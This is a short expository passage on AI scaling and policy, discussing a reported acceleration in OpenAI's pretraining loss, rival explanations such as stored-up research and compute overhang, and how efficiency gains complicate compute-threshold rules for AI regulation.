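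OpenAI's recent models may be an example of stored-up improvements arriving together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published data on how well the company's models predict unseen text after their first stage of training. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. One explanation is that AI has sped up the research. Another, offered by a forum contributor in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and used computing capacity that had built up. On that account, both kinds of overhang were released within months. The published curve doesn't show how much of the improvement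 came from better methods and how much from larger runs.

Unused efficiency also complicates rules based on computation. A fiftyfold saving would cut a training run of $10^{26}$ operations to $2 \times 10^{24}$. That is below both the $10^{26}$ threshold that Anthropic called a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law and the $10^{25}$ threshold it has recommended since June 2026. Lorica relays a related concern from Anthropic that laboratories under a limit on this first stage of training could spend the time finding better ways to train, then make a sudden jump when the limit rose. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest the opposite effect. If the largest gains appear only in large runs, a limit on computation would also make them harder to discover.
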